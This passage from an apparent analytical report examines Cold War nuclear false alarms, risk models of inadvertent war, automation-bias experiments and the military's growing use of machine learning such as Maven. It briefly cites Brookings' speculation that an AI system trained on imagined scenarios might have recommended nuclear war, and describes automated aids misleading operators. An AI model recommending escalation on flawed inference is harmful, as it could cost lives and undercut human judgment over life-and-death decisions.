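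The best evidence that the false alarms did not come close to war is that no American president is known to have received one as a believed attack. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, knew of no American missile attack conference, the level of conference that includes the president. Tertrais also cites presidential directives of 1980 and 1981, which stated that the United States would not rely on launching missiles on warning. This evidence is weaker because the 1980 directive also ordered planners to provide that option.

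The two sides often describe the same events differently. Tertrais counts an officer's good judgment among the barriers, while Lewis and colleagues treat it as having saved a failing system. A fairer test is whether another trained officer in the same post would probably have reached the same conclusion. By that test, the American computer alarms support Tertrais's view, because officers at several command posts rejected the displays after checking them against sensor feeds that engineers had provided for that purpose. Petrov's and Perroots's decisions depended more on the individual. Even so, Podvig's account of the officers above Petrov makes it doubtful that Petrov's decision alone prevented a war.

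### What is missing from the record

Lewis and colleagues warn that their 13 cases may be a complete list or only the known part of a much larger number. Countries that release more records look more prone to error, while almost nothing is public about incidents in China or North Korea. Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet general, attributed frequent false alarms to unreliable equipment, but most records that could show how officers handled these alarms remain closed.

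American records have gaps too. Barrett and colleagues point out that NORAD has not released its false alarm rates since the mid-1980s. The public knows of few later American alarms, but this may reflect secrecy as much as better equipment.

These gaps distort the record in both directions. Officials have reasons to hide embarrassing failures, which makes the danger look smaller. Writers prefer to repeat dramatic stories, which makes it look larger, as the accounts of the Thule moon alarm and Brzezinski's telephone calls show. Lists of near misses also count different things. In a chapter on using case studies to assess nuclear risk, Bennett identifies 12 cases in which leaders used nuclear weapons or might have considered using them, and separately counts 13 close calls of accidental or unauthorized detonation. Such lists are not random samples of false alarms.

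An alarm that ended in general war might leave nobody to write its history. Imagine 100 versions of the Cold War, each with four serious alarms and an even chance of war at each one. About 94 would end in war. In the other six, historians would find four alarms and no war, just as they would if such alarms were harmless. If historians survive only in the versions without war, they cannot tell from the peaceful outcome alone whether the alarms were dangerous. Some historians might survive a nuclear war, however, so the outcome still has some value as evidence.

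The details of each alarm are more informative than its outcome. Hellman compares 66 years without nuclear war to 66 coin tosses that all came up tails. The coin is probably weighted heavily toward tails if every toss landed flat at once, but heads was more likely than the results suggest if some tosses teetered on the edge first. President Kennedy put the odds of war in the Cuban crisis between one in three and even, which would count as teetering. The alarms of November 1979 and June 1980 seem to have come less close to war, because contrary evidence appeared within minutes and none of them led to a missile attack conference. Even so, the Union of Concerned Scientists describes missile crews going to their highest alert in 1979, and the New York Times reported that crews went on higher alert in June 1980.

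### What a peaceful run can prove

A simple calculation shows how little the outcomes prove by themselves. Suppose that every serious alarm has the same chance *p* of causing a war, and that the alarms are independent. The chance that *n* alarms all pass peacefully is then:

(1 − *p*)^*n*

The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which such a peaceful run would have only a 5 percent chance of happening. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives:

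upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

Four alarms give a bound of 53 percent, because 0.05^(1/4) is about 0.47. The result depends heavily on what one decides to count:

| Events counted | Number | Upper bound on the chance of war per event |
|---|---|---|
| Threat assessment conferences, January 1979 to June 1980 | 4 | 53% |
| A hypothetical list of serious alarms | 20 | 14% |
| Missile display conferences on possible threats in the same 18 months | 147 | 2% |
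| Routine missile display conferences in those months | 3,703 | 0.08% |

These bounds give the highest chance of war consistent with the record, not an estimate of the actual chance. Four alarms that ended peacefully are compatible with a 50 percent chance of war each time, but also with a one-in-a-million chance. Adding thousands of routine conferences lowers the bound only if we assume that an ordinary Soviet test launch was as dangerous as a false warning of a large missile attack.

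A long peace cannot prove that the risk of war from a false alarm is tiny. According to Lewis and colleagues, a 1955 US Army report suggested 1 in 100,000 per year as the acceptable chance of a hydrogen bomb detonating by accident in the United States. It would take about 300,000 years without a war from a false alarm to show with 95 percent confidence that the chance of one was that low.

The alarms were not independent of each other. The same chip is suspected of causing the alarms of 3 and 6 June 1980, and officers handled the second faster because they had learned from the first. Engineers repaired many of the faults, so the old alarms may overstate the danger from the same equipment today.

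Most of the false alarms happened when leaders had little reason to expect war, and procedures could change in a crisis. In their *Appendix and Supplement* (2013), Barrett and colleagues quote Bruce Blair's finding that NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, meaning information about how likely an attack was. Positive indications from any two were enough for a high-confidence assessment. In a severe crisis, intelligence could already be positive, so a single false sensor report would be enough.

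This weakened dual phenomenology when leaders were most likely to believe they were under attack. In October 1979, radar picked up an old rocket body, and that track could have met the requirement if intelligence had also pointed to war. Blair found that NORAD might treat an unexplained sensor failure in a crisis as a sign of attack. Twenty false alarms in calm periods would therefore be very weak evidence of what one might lead to in a crisis.

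### A model of inadvertent war

Barrett and colleagues tried to estimate the risk by dividing it into steps. They defined inadvertent war as one in which a country wrongly concludes that it is under attack and launches what it believes is a counterattack. Their fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of events that could produce a failure, has a main path that works like this:

annual rate of war = serious false alarms per year × chance that an alarm reaches leaders as an attack × chance that they launch

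They calculated this for calm periods and crises, then added the results. For crises, they also included lower-level alarms that officers could not resolve before leaders had to decide. They also allowed for one country mistaking a terrorist nuclear explosion for an attack by the other, but this contributed little.

They based the false alarm rate on American figures from 1977 to 1983, which showed 43 to 255 missile display conferences a year and either zero or two threat assessment conferences. Odom had reported a third threat assessment conference by June 1978, so this count is uncertain. They assumed that Russian alarms occurred at similar rates. They put the most likely chance of a major crisis at 2 percent a year, based on one Cuban missile crisis in 50 years, and assumed that each crisis would last 13 to 30 days.

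The share of alarms left unresolved depended heavily on how long leaders had to decide. In the model, officers took an assumed average of 3.5 minutes to resolve a lower-level alarm, with longer cases increasingly rare. If Russian leaders had 16 minutes to decide, only about 1 percent of alarms would remain unresolved. For missiles from a nearby submarine, the most likely decision time in the model was effectively zero, so almost every alarm would still be unresolved.

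The chance that a leader would launch was much harder to estimate. Barrett and colleagues started by treating every probability from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely, then adjusted for any known cases. If leaders have faced *n* such alarms and never launched, this method gives an average launch probability of 1/(*n* + 2). They had one case for calm periods, the 1995 rocket, which gives one in three, and none for crises, which gives one in two. Both figures mainly reflect the lack of data and are not evidence that leaders were that willing to launch.

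The researchers drew 10,000 sets of values from their ranges and calculated the annual probability of war for each set.

| Assumption | Mean | Median | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders might launch in calm periods or crises | 2% | 0.9% | 0.02% to 7% |
| Leaders might launch only in crises | 1% | 0.3% | 0.001% to 5% |

They checked the means against the 37 peaceful years from 1975 to 2012, which give an upper bound of 8 percent a year. This is a weak test because those years of peace would be unsurprising under very different levels of risk. The chance of passing through the period without an inadvertent war would be about 47 percent at a constant risk of 2 percent a year, and more than 99 percent at 0.02 percent.

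Barrett and colleagues advised readers to give more weight to ranges and trends than to individual results. They thought some inputs were probably too high, but the model also left out many ways a war could start. The model is more useful for comparing precautions. The median risk fell from 0.9 to 0.3 percent a year if both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, because leaders would have more time. That comparison still depends on the same assumptions about how alarms develop.

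Other estimates do not settle the question. Hellman had put the chance that deterrence between the United States and Russia would fail, from any cause, at about 1 percent a year. More recently, the statistician Nate Silver has assumed about 0.35 percent a year for large-scale nuclear war. Barrett's later report for the RAND Corporation, *False Alarms, True Dangers?*, extended the discussion to military exercises and other events that a country might misread. Because no such war has happened, none of these estimates can be checked closely against experience.

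### The Norwegian rocket of January 1995

The model's launch probability for calm periods is based on one case, which is disputed. On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a four-stage rocket from Andøya, in northern Norway, to study the northern lights. It rose to 1,453 kilometers, according to the US European Command (EUCOM). Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice never reached the Russian radar operators. In 1962, a similar failure had left the Moorestown crew without notice of a passing satellite.

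The Russian warning system reported the civilian rocket as a ballistic missile. General Anatoly Sokolov, who served in that system, said that a civilian rocket and a nuclear missile look practically the same early in flight, according to the Nuclear Museum. The rocket's path also resembled that of an American Trident missile launched from a submarine. Russian officers had considered that an attack might begin with one such missile exploding high above the country to blind its radars. Petrov's argument that nobody would start a war with only a few missiles was therefore less reassuring in this case.

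Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020) collects conflicting accounts of what followed. President Boris Yeltsin said he had followed the rocket's flight and, for the first time, used the nuclear briefcase that connected him to military commanders. Peter Pry, a former CIA official, called the incident "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age". Joseph Cirincione, an arms-control specialist, wrote that he believed senior officers had advised Yeltsin to launch, but the quoted passage gives no evidence for this.

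Nikolai Sokov, a former Russian diplomat, also wrote that the alarm activated the briefcase. But in his account, officials assessed the situation within minutes, and the alert reportedly never reached the crews at the missile bases. An officer quoted in the Russian newspaper *Izvestia* said the rocket was heading toward Spitsbergen and required no extraordinary action.

Podvig doubts that the alarm reached Yeltsin. He thinks it probably stopped at the command center of the early-warning army, and he finds it plausible that officials staged the briefcase scene the next day. The war in Chechnya had damaged Russia's military reputation, and the story reminded other countries of Russia's nuclear weapons. The story also helped the forces that ran the warning system, which were resisting a takeover by another service. Podvig rates the danger at 3 out of 10 and sees no way the incident could have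 led to a launch, because standard procedure was to wait for nuclear explosions on Russian territory.

Yeltsin was a direct witness, but he had a political reason to exaggerate. This does not prove he invented the story, and Podvig relies partly on conversations with people who knew the system. It remains unsettled whether the briefcase was active that day. The evidence that Yeltsin nearly ordered a launch is much weaker. Even if he followed the rocket's path as he claimed, he could have done so while officers checked the alarm, without believing that an attack was under way.

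If Podvig is right, the rocket never tested a leader's willingness to launch, and *n* in Barrett and colleagues' estimate falls from one to zero. The average launch probability in calm periods then rises from one in three to one in two, which would increase the average calm-period risk by half. Evidence that the best-known incident was harmless would therefore raise the estimated risk. This is because the method counts a dangerous alarm that ends without a launch as evidence that a launch is less likely, and the estimate uses almost no other data.

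### How people learn from near misses

People can make a similar inference without a formula. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley (2008) asked participants to judge a manager who had skipped precautions on an unmanned space mission. All participants read about the same decisions, but some read that the mission had succeeded, others that it had failed, and others that it had run into trouble and survived only by chance. Participants rated the manager about as favorably when the mission survived by chance as when it clearly succeeded.

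In another experiment, participants had to decide whether a Mars rover should keep driving through dangerous weather. Those who learned that earlier missions had escaped damage felt the risk was smaller and were more willing to continue, even though they received the same estimate of the probability of failure as the others. Treating repeated success as evidence of safety can be reasonable, but these participants already had a probability that should have included that evidence.

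Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin later found that the description of a near miss also mattered. People who saw a past hurricane as a disaster that had not happened tended to take fewer precautions, but this effect weakened or reversed when the description stressed how nearly the disaster had happened. Officials who agreed on every fact about a false alarm could therefore make different decisions depending on whether it was described as "the system worked" or "we were lucky".

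These experiments used hypothetical choices, and missile-warning officers had far more training than the participants and stronger reasons to be careful. Still, the results make Marshall Shulman's 1979 warning about "complacency" more credible. The brief alarm of 28 May 1980 may be an example, since NORAD kept the same equipment in service afterward, but no available record shows that the harmless ending made anyone less concerned.

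## What the cases have in common and what experiments add

The table compares the main cases. The times are how long people had to judge the warning or how long they took, depending on which is recorded.

| Case | Where the error entered | What people saw or heard | Separate evidence | Time | Action taken | What exposed the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thule, 1960 | Radar detected the moon | Missile attack at the highest alarm level | Telephone line to the radar site | About 15 minutes of warning | None recorded | No predicted impact points |
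| Volk Field, 1962 | Miswired alarm | Klaxon ordering takeoff | Duluth, where the alarm began | Minutes | Nuclear-armed fighters began to taxi | Contact with Duluth |
| Moorestown, 1962 | Practice tape and a passing satellite | One missile from Cuba | None, because other radars were down | A few minutes | None by SAC | No explosion in Florida |
| 9 November 1979 | Test data in live computers | Mass attack | Direct satellite and radar feeds | Under 6 minutes | Fighters and the president's command aircraft took off | Working sensors showed no missiles |
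| 3 and 6 June 1980 | Probably a failed chip | Changing missile counts | Direct feeds and calls to NORAD | 2 to 3 minutes | Bomber crews started engines | Empty sensors and erratic numbers |
| Petrov, 1983 | Probably sunlight on a satellite's detectors | Five missiles | Very little at first | About 5 minutes | Petrov reported a false alarm | Small attack; later, no impacts |
| Able Archer, 1983 | KGB's premise of a planned attack | Signs of NATO preparations | Agents at NATO headquarters | Days | Soviet air units went on alert | Exercise ended without an attack |
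| Vincennes, 1988 | Misread transponder and altitude data | Reports of a descending F-14 | Altitude on the consoles; USS Sides | 3 minutes 40 seconds | Crew shot down an airliner | Nothing before impact |
| Norwegian rocket, 1995 | Launch notice never arrived | Possible submarine missile | The rocket's path | Minutes | Disputed, but no launch | Path led toward Spitsbergen |
| Patriot, 2003 | Software misclassified aircraft | Incoming missiles | Almost none | Not public | Crews shot down two aircraft | Nothing before impact |

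### A separate source, consulted in time

The wider set of cases supports the comparison with the air-defense crews, since people usually caught the error when they had access to a source that did not share the fault and enough time to check it.

This pattern has exceptions. NORAD in 1962 and Petrov in 1983 avoided a mistake without a second source, and the Vincennes crew had one but did not use it. A second source therefore helps only if someone has a reason to check it.

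The origin of the error mattered less. Officers caught mistakes that began in a radar, a wire, a test program and an outgoing message. The apparent size of the attack did not determine the outcome either, since officers rejected warnings of a mass attack in 1979 and of five missiles in 1983.

The ten cases in the table cannot show how much a separate source mattered by itself, because the missile-warning officers generally also had the advantages of reversible first steps and superiors who held the final decision.

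### Three theories of accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow published *Normal Accidents* in 1984, five years after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He argued that two properties make some systems prone to disaster. One is complexity, where parts can affect each other in ways that neither designers nor operators expect. The other is tight coupling, where one step follows another so quickly and rigidly that people have little chance to intervene. In a system with both, small faults will sometimes combine into a serious accident. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the design, not because they are frequent.

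The theory describes how the false alarms began very well. A practice tape and a satellite were each harmless on their own, and a line test was harmless until a chip failed. Nobody had planned for these combinations. The theory explains less well how the alarms ended. Officers had a few minutes of slack and sensor feeds they could check, so the system was less tightly coupled where they made decisions than in the computers. The claim that accidents must happen "sometimes" is also hard to refute, because it is compatible with a peaceful record of any realistic length.

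High-reliability theory is based on studies of organizations that run dangerous technology with few accidents. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, at the University of California, Berkeley, studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and other such operations. Researchers in this tradition attribute the low number of accidents to constant training, backup equipment and people, leaders who put safety first, and staff who are allowed to act on their own judgment and can report mistakes without fear.

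The American alarms offer some support for the theory. Engineers had provided the direct feeds, duty officers had held thousands of conferences, and NORAD handled the alarm of 6 June much faster than the one three days earlier. But NORAD tested software on live computers after failing to get money for separate ones, and it kept no record of false data before June 1980. Patriot's transponder check kept failing in exercises, and nobody fixed it. The theory's advice about local authority also carries a risk, since Captain Rogers had that authority and used it on a false report.

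Command posts also differ from aircraft carriers in the feedback their crews get. A carrier's crew lands aircraft every day and quickly learns when a procedure is bad. Missile-warning officers got the same kind of feedback about test launches and false alarms, but never about a real attack.

Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* and found that Perrow's fit the nuclear record better. He added that organizations protect their own interests by hiding embarrassing errors, so they learn less than they should. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his argument, the alarms of 1979 and 1980 resulted from deeper design faults in the command system. Officials preferred to blame a cheap chip or a person with the wrong tape, and persuaded themselves that the system was "foolproof".

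The unproven story about the tape fits this argument, as does Petrov's reprimand over his logbook. But the word "foolproof" is unfair to Harold Brown, who warned Carter that another false alert might come, and the repairs of 1980 show that the military did learn.

Still, most of these repairs addressed only the fault behind the last alarm. The false alarm caused by the moon was followed by one involving satellites, and the one caused by test data was followed by one caused by a chip. Sagan's version explains this pattern better than the others, since an organization that treats each alarm as an isolated defect will fix that defect and leave the next one in place. High-reliability theory better explains what happened in the minutes after an alarm began.

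### Backups that cause failures

Perrow and Sagan were both skeptical of the usual remedy of adding another safeguard, because a safeguard is also a part that can fail. In 1966, a metal plate installed for safety broke loose in the Fermi reactor near Detroit, blocked the coolant, and caused some of the fuel to melt. Similarly, NORAD's false alarm in June 1980 came through a message meant to check that its lines were working.

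Sagan returned to the subject in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), an article about guarding nuclear sites. He gave three reasons why more protection can make things worse. A single cause may disable several safeguards, people may do less because they expect a colleague to do it, and operators may take more risks because they feel protected.

A little arithmetic shows how much a shared cause matters. Take the invented figures used earlier for two sensor networks, each of which gives a false indication in one hour out of a thousand. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong together about once in 114 years. Now suppose that 5 percent of each network's false indications come from a cause that affects both, such as a computer that processes their data. Then:

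joint rate ≈ (0.05 × 1/1,000) + (0.95 × 1/1,000)² ≈ 1/19,600 per hour

That is one joint false alarm every two and a quarter years. Almost all come from the first term, the shared cause. Adding a third network that uses the same computer would hardly change the result.

The rule for combining the networks also matters. If forces react when either network shows an attack, there will be a false alarm about every three weeks instead of every six. If they react only when both do, false alarms become rare, but the forces will fail to react to more real attacks. Two networks that each detect 99 percent of attacks will both detect only 98 percent. SAC reacted to any indication until June 1980, so each additional source of warning exposed its bombers to more false alarms.

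Sagan's second reason applies when people serve as backups. Four sailors on the Vincennes reported the same descent, and the air-defense adviser passed the report on because he trusted them. Sagan's third reason is harder to find in the record. Marshall Shulman's remark about complacency comes closest, because officials have less reason to prevent false alarms if they count on duty officers to catch them.

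### Students with an imperfect aid

Unlike case histories, experiments can show what the same people would have done without the machine. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared people in a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes what is evidently the same experiment in more detail.

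Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched four gauges and a map. Over eight sessions of about eight minutes each, they had to press a button in response to 100 events. Half the students had an aid that announced events and said what to do. It failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

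| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events the aid handled correctly | 83.0 correct responses | 71.9 correct responses |
| 6 events the aid did not announce | 2.44 missed | 0.18 missed |
| 6 wrong instructions | 3.92 followed | Not applicable |
| All 100 events | 88.7 correct responses | 83.7 correct responses |

Missing an event is called an omission error, and following a wrong instruction is called a commission error. Only one student followed none of the wrong instructions, and 23 percent followed all six. The students did not trust the aid blindly, since they estimated that it was about 82 percent reliable when it was 94 percent reliable. Those who saw it as taking over responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds.

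The students with the aid did better overall, although Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) took the results as a warning about modern cockpits. They gave about 11 more correct responses than the students without it on the events the aid handled properly, and about 6 fewer on the other 12. The aid therefore does more harm than good if a mistake on one of those 12 events is more than about 1.8 times as harmful as a mistake on the rest. There is no reason to think that is true in a game with gauges, but in missile warning one commission error could outweigh any number of small gains.

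Skitka then tested several remedies on another 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. On average, they missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Pairs did no better than individuals. If two people had each missed 31 percent of the events independently, both would have missed the same event about a tenth of the time, or 0.6 of the six. The co-pilots also had multiplication problems to do, but the second officer on most watches has other duties too.

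Putting the word "Verify" beside each instruction made no difference, and telling students that they must check every instruction did not reliably help either. Only explaining automation bias to them reduced commission errors, from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, which means they still followed more than 40% of the wrong instructions. The explanation did not change omission errors.

In their 2010 review of the wider research, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that over-reliance affects experts as well as beginners and teams as well as individuals, and that neither practice nor instructions reliably prevent it. They attributed it mainly to attention. People with several tasks watch the automated one less closely, and sometimes look at the right instrument without taking in what it shows.

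That explanation suits both the students, who were steering while they watched the gauges, and the Vincennes crew, who were fighting gunboats.

### Civilians and cadets

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) used a military task and a much larger sample of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The experimenters described the adviser either as thoroughly tested or as still in testing, and chose at random whether the advice was correct.

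The researchers expected people with a little knowledge of AI to rely on it most. In their statistical model, the chance of switching after AI advice was 20 percent for people with the least background in AI, 25 percent near the middle of the scale and 16 percent at the top. Participants were also more likely to switch when the adviser was thoroughly tested, and less likely when they had done well during practice.

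The curve is weaker evidence of automation bias than it looks. Three-quarters of the participants scored below about 0.31 on a background scale from 0 to 1, so the fall at the upper end is based on few people. Switching answers was not necessarily a mistake either, because some of the advice was right. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds with two choices each, where guessing would average 2.5. Someone who is guessing has good reason to listen to an adviser with "extensive testing and training".

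236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, took the same test in May 2025. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier sample. The comparison covered only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could check the answer against a guide.

Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 percent of these rounds and civilians in 9 percent, but only some of the advice was wrong. When it was wrong, cadets followed it an estimated 8 percent of the time and civilians 18 percent, based on a model that adjusted for practice scores, attitudes and background. Cadets switched nearly twice as often for a thoroughly tested adviser as for one still in testing, while civilians switched almost equally often for both.

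Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may explain the difference, but do not claim to have proved it. The cadets were better at the task, scoring 77 percent during practice against the civilians' 52 percent, and a statistical adjustment may not fully account for that advantage. The civilians also took the test in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. Fewer than half the invited cadets completed the survey, which earned them a bonus of 0.1 percent of their course points.

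The study also measured algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgment. Both groups reportedly rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of the rounds, but these rejections may include many cases in which the advice agreed with an answer that was already right. Participants counted as following advice only if they changed their answer. According to the paper, the count covers only rounds in which the advice contradicted the first answer, yet its total of 1,592 civilian rounds is close to the result of counting every easier round with AI advice (702 people × 5 rounds × 45 percent ≈ 1,580).

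Commentators have trouble applying the same labels to real events. Kania (2018), in *The Critical Human Element in the Machine Age of Warfare*, writes that Aegis misidentified the Iranian airliner and that the crew trusted the system too much. Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis correctly identified an airliner and that the crew rejected its output. Admiral Fogarty's investigation supports neither version. It found that Aegis recorded correct data but did not identify the aircraft as an airliner, and that the crew labeled it an F-14.

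### The tasks that automation leaves to people

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, including the hardest task, which is to take over when something unexpected has gone wrong. But operators who only watch a machine lose the skills they would need to do this, and people are bad at watching a display on which little happens. Better instructions cannot solve this problem, and the most reliable systems may therefore require the most training.

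The machines in the table support her first point. Horowitz and colleagues note that systems built on fixed rules do well in predictable settings and often badly in new ones. The moon in 1960 and probably the sunlight in 1983 fell outside those rules, so the officers had to deal with the resulting alarms.

Her second point applies only partly to the officers, who had daily practice with odd signals but little with a failed computer. That lack of practice may partly explain the confusion of 3 June 1980. Improving a warning system could make the problem worse by removing the routine errors that keep people alert. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied.

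The obvious remedy is to rehearse with simulated failures and attacks. These rehearsals need equipment that cannot send its data to the live system, because simulated attacks contributed to false alarms in 1962 and 1979.

### Learning to ignore alarms

Too many false alarms can make people stop responding, which is the opposite of the effect a reliable machine has. Horowitz and Kahn cite research in which people distrusted a system more after seeing it fail, even when it was normally very reliable.

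James Bliss and colleagues found in a 1995 laboratory study that most people responded to alarms about as often as they believed the alarms to be true. This strategy works badly. If one alarm in 100 is real and an operator responds to one in 100 without being able to tell real from false, 99 out of 100 real alarms will go unanswered. When a missed attack would be disastrous, it is better to respond to every alarm with a step that takes little effort, or to look for evidence that separates the real alarms from the false ones, and the missile display conferences did both.

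It is impossible to tell from the historical record how serious this danger was. Every American and Soviet missile warning in the table was false, so an officer who disbelieved all of them would have been right every time. This is partly why Petrov's distrust of his system looks wise. The bomber alerts of 1980 also do not prove that SAC's officers still took the display seriously on 6 June, because their instructions required them to alert the crews whether or not they believed it.

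Brown worried in 1980 that repeated false alarms would make officers ignore a real one. No public test of missile-warning officers shows whether he was right. Experiments on over-trust do not show this either, because people may follow an aid too readily in one setting and learn to ignore it in another.

### From the laboratory to the command post

The experiments show that a fallible aid can make people miss things they would otherwise have seen, even with accurate instruments in front of them. Their percentages do not apply to missile warning, where a serious false alarm might come once in several years. Skitka's aid was wrong in 12 of 100 events, and Horowitz and Kahn chose at random whether their adviser was right. If Lyell and Coiera are right about consistently accurate aids, laboratory tests may understate how readily people believe a system that almost never fails.

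Other differences suggest that officers would be more likely than students to question an automated system. An officer who reads that 200 missiles are on their way has trained to check the warning and has much more reason to do so than a student, who has little to lose by pressing the wrong button. The officers' display also contradicted what they knew about how an attack would look, whereas nothing about a wrong gauge instruction was implausible.

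The cadet study is closer to military work, but its West Point cadets had not yet served as officers, and they worked alone on still pictures. The study could not measure omission errors, because participants who received no advice had no chance to revise their answers. Kahn and colleagues recommend similar tests with sergeants, mid-career officers and other services.

They also acknowledge a risk outside their design. If standing procedures call for more trust in an algorithm than its accuracy justifies, harm may result even when nobody on duty is biased. SAC's alert instructions worked in much this way in June 1980. An experiment that gives one person a free choice between two answers cannot detect that kind of error.

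## Machine learning in military decision support

Cold War warning computers followed rules that programmers had written. A machine learning program instead derives its rules from examples, such as a large collection of photographs in which people have labeled the tanks. The US military now uses machine learning on a large scale to find targets and plan operations. It has moved more slowly in nuclear warning, where most uses are still in development or only proposed.

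### Targeting and planning

The main American tool is the Maven Smart System, which began in 2017 as a project to label objects in drone video. The software company Palantir later built it into a platform that combines data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports to pick out possible targets. Palantir says people remain responsible for selecting and approving targets, according to *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), a Reuters report published by Newsmax.

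Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* (2026) describes Maven's display. Software trained on millions of labeled images draws yellow boxes around possible targets and blue outlines around friendly forces and no-strike zones. Another feature proposes a weapon for each target.

In March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a program of record, a status that brings stable long-term funding. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that a Pentagon official said in September that more than 100,000 people used the system, twice as many as in January. The Marine Corps opened it to all its commands a month later, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026). NATO acquired its own version in 2025.

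Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, credits Maven with helping the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during the 2026 war against Iran. That is an average of about one target every four minutes. Stanley did not say how many of the targets the system had identified correctly. According to Tom's Hardware, an American admiral said Maven could generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour, and one Army corps reportedly used about 20 people for work that had once taken 2,000. If 20 people had to review 1,000 recommendations in an hour, each recommendation would get an average of 72 seconds of one person's time. The two claims may not describe the same operation, but they show how little time people could have to review each recommendation.

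In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, Agahi (2026) cites an American strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, as a warning about acting on flawed intelligence. The strike killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Her account does not establish that an AI tool caused the error.

The military also uses language models, which generate text by predicting likely words. Maven has used Anthropic's model Claude, although the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk during a dispute over safety limits. A separate Pentagon portal, GenAI.mil, offers models from Google, OpenAI and xAI, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* (2026).

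### What nuclear forces have adopted and ruled out

Admiral Richard Correll, the head of US Strategic Command, which controls American nuclear forces, has said that the Pentagon is modernizing nuclear command and communications and integrating AI. His remark, reported in Defense Daily's *STRATCOM*, leaves open what the AI would do. In War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), Paul Scharre and Michael Depp said that nuclear uses of AI were "clearly taking a back seat" to planning and intelligence. They mentioned the cybersecurity of nuclear command systems as one area of progress.

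The table separates tools in use from those that developers have announced or analysts have suggested. Agahi describes the four warning applications.

| Status | Tool | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| In use | Maven Smart System | Combines data, identifies possible targets and proposes weapons |
| In use | Language models on GenAI.mil | General work by Pentagon staff |
| In development in 2024 | Northrop Grumman software for the US Space Force | Removes false missile tracks by checking an object's speed, shape and altitude |
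| Announced in 2026 | Defense Innovation Unit project | Links satellite, radar and intelligence data to find space and missile threats |
| Proposed | Plume comparison | Matches a suspected launch with the infrared light of earlier missiles |
| Proposed | Sensor monitoring | Finds unusual readings that point to faulty equipment |

American satellites were already comparing plumes in 1980. A machine learning program might do this better by finding features that nobody thought to specify.

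According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will control decisions to use nuclear weapons. China and the United States publicly agreed on this in November 2024. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* traces that agreement to five years of unofficial talks that Brookings helped organize.

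These pledges do not cover the warnings and advice that people receive before they decide. The American system of June 1980 would have met the same standard, because no computer had the authority to launch missiles. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, an interview with two former American officials, treats the agreement as only a starting point, because AI is beginning to enter command and early-warning systems.

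The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*, a critical article that draws on government documents and contract records, describes AI entering "left of launch" operations, which aim to predict and prevent a nuclear launch. An AI tool for this purpose would resemble the KGB's RYAN project more than a missile warning system, and its errors would be as hard to expose as RYAN's. If a country destroyed the suspected launchers, it might never learn whether the prediction had been right.

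### Learning from attacks that never happened

A machine learning system needs examples of whatever it must recognize. Developers have plenty of examples of rocket launches, because satellites have recorded them almost daily for decades. But no country has ever launched a nuclear missile attack, so developers can only get examples of one by simulating it.

A model trained on simulations learns their assumptions along with the physics of missile flight. If every simulated attack involved hundreds of missiles, the model would probably reject an alarm like Petrov's, but it might also reject a real attack by five missiles. If the designers included many small attacks, it would probably be less likely to reject the alarm. Either way, its output would depend partly on a guess about enemy plans, even though it would appear to be based only on sensor data.

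Brookings argues that an AI system trained on imagined scenarios and the doctrine of the time might have chosen war in the Cuban missile crisis or in 1983. This is speculative, since no such system was built, and Brookings concedes that a very good one might have recommended restraint. The concern about training is still reasonable, because a model cannot easily learn caution from scenarios in which every warning is real.

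The alarm of November 1979, caused by test data that simulated an attack, suggests a more specific danger. A model trained on similar simulations could have rated the warning as highly credible because it matched the training scenarios almost perfectly. To reject the warning, the model would have needed the direct sensor data that the officers used.

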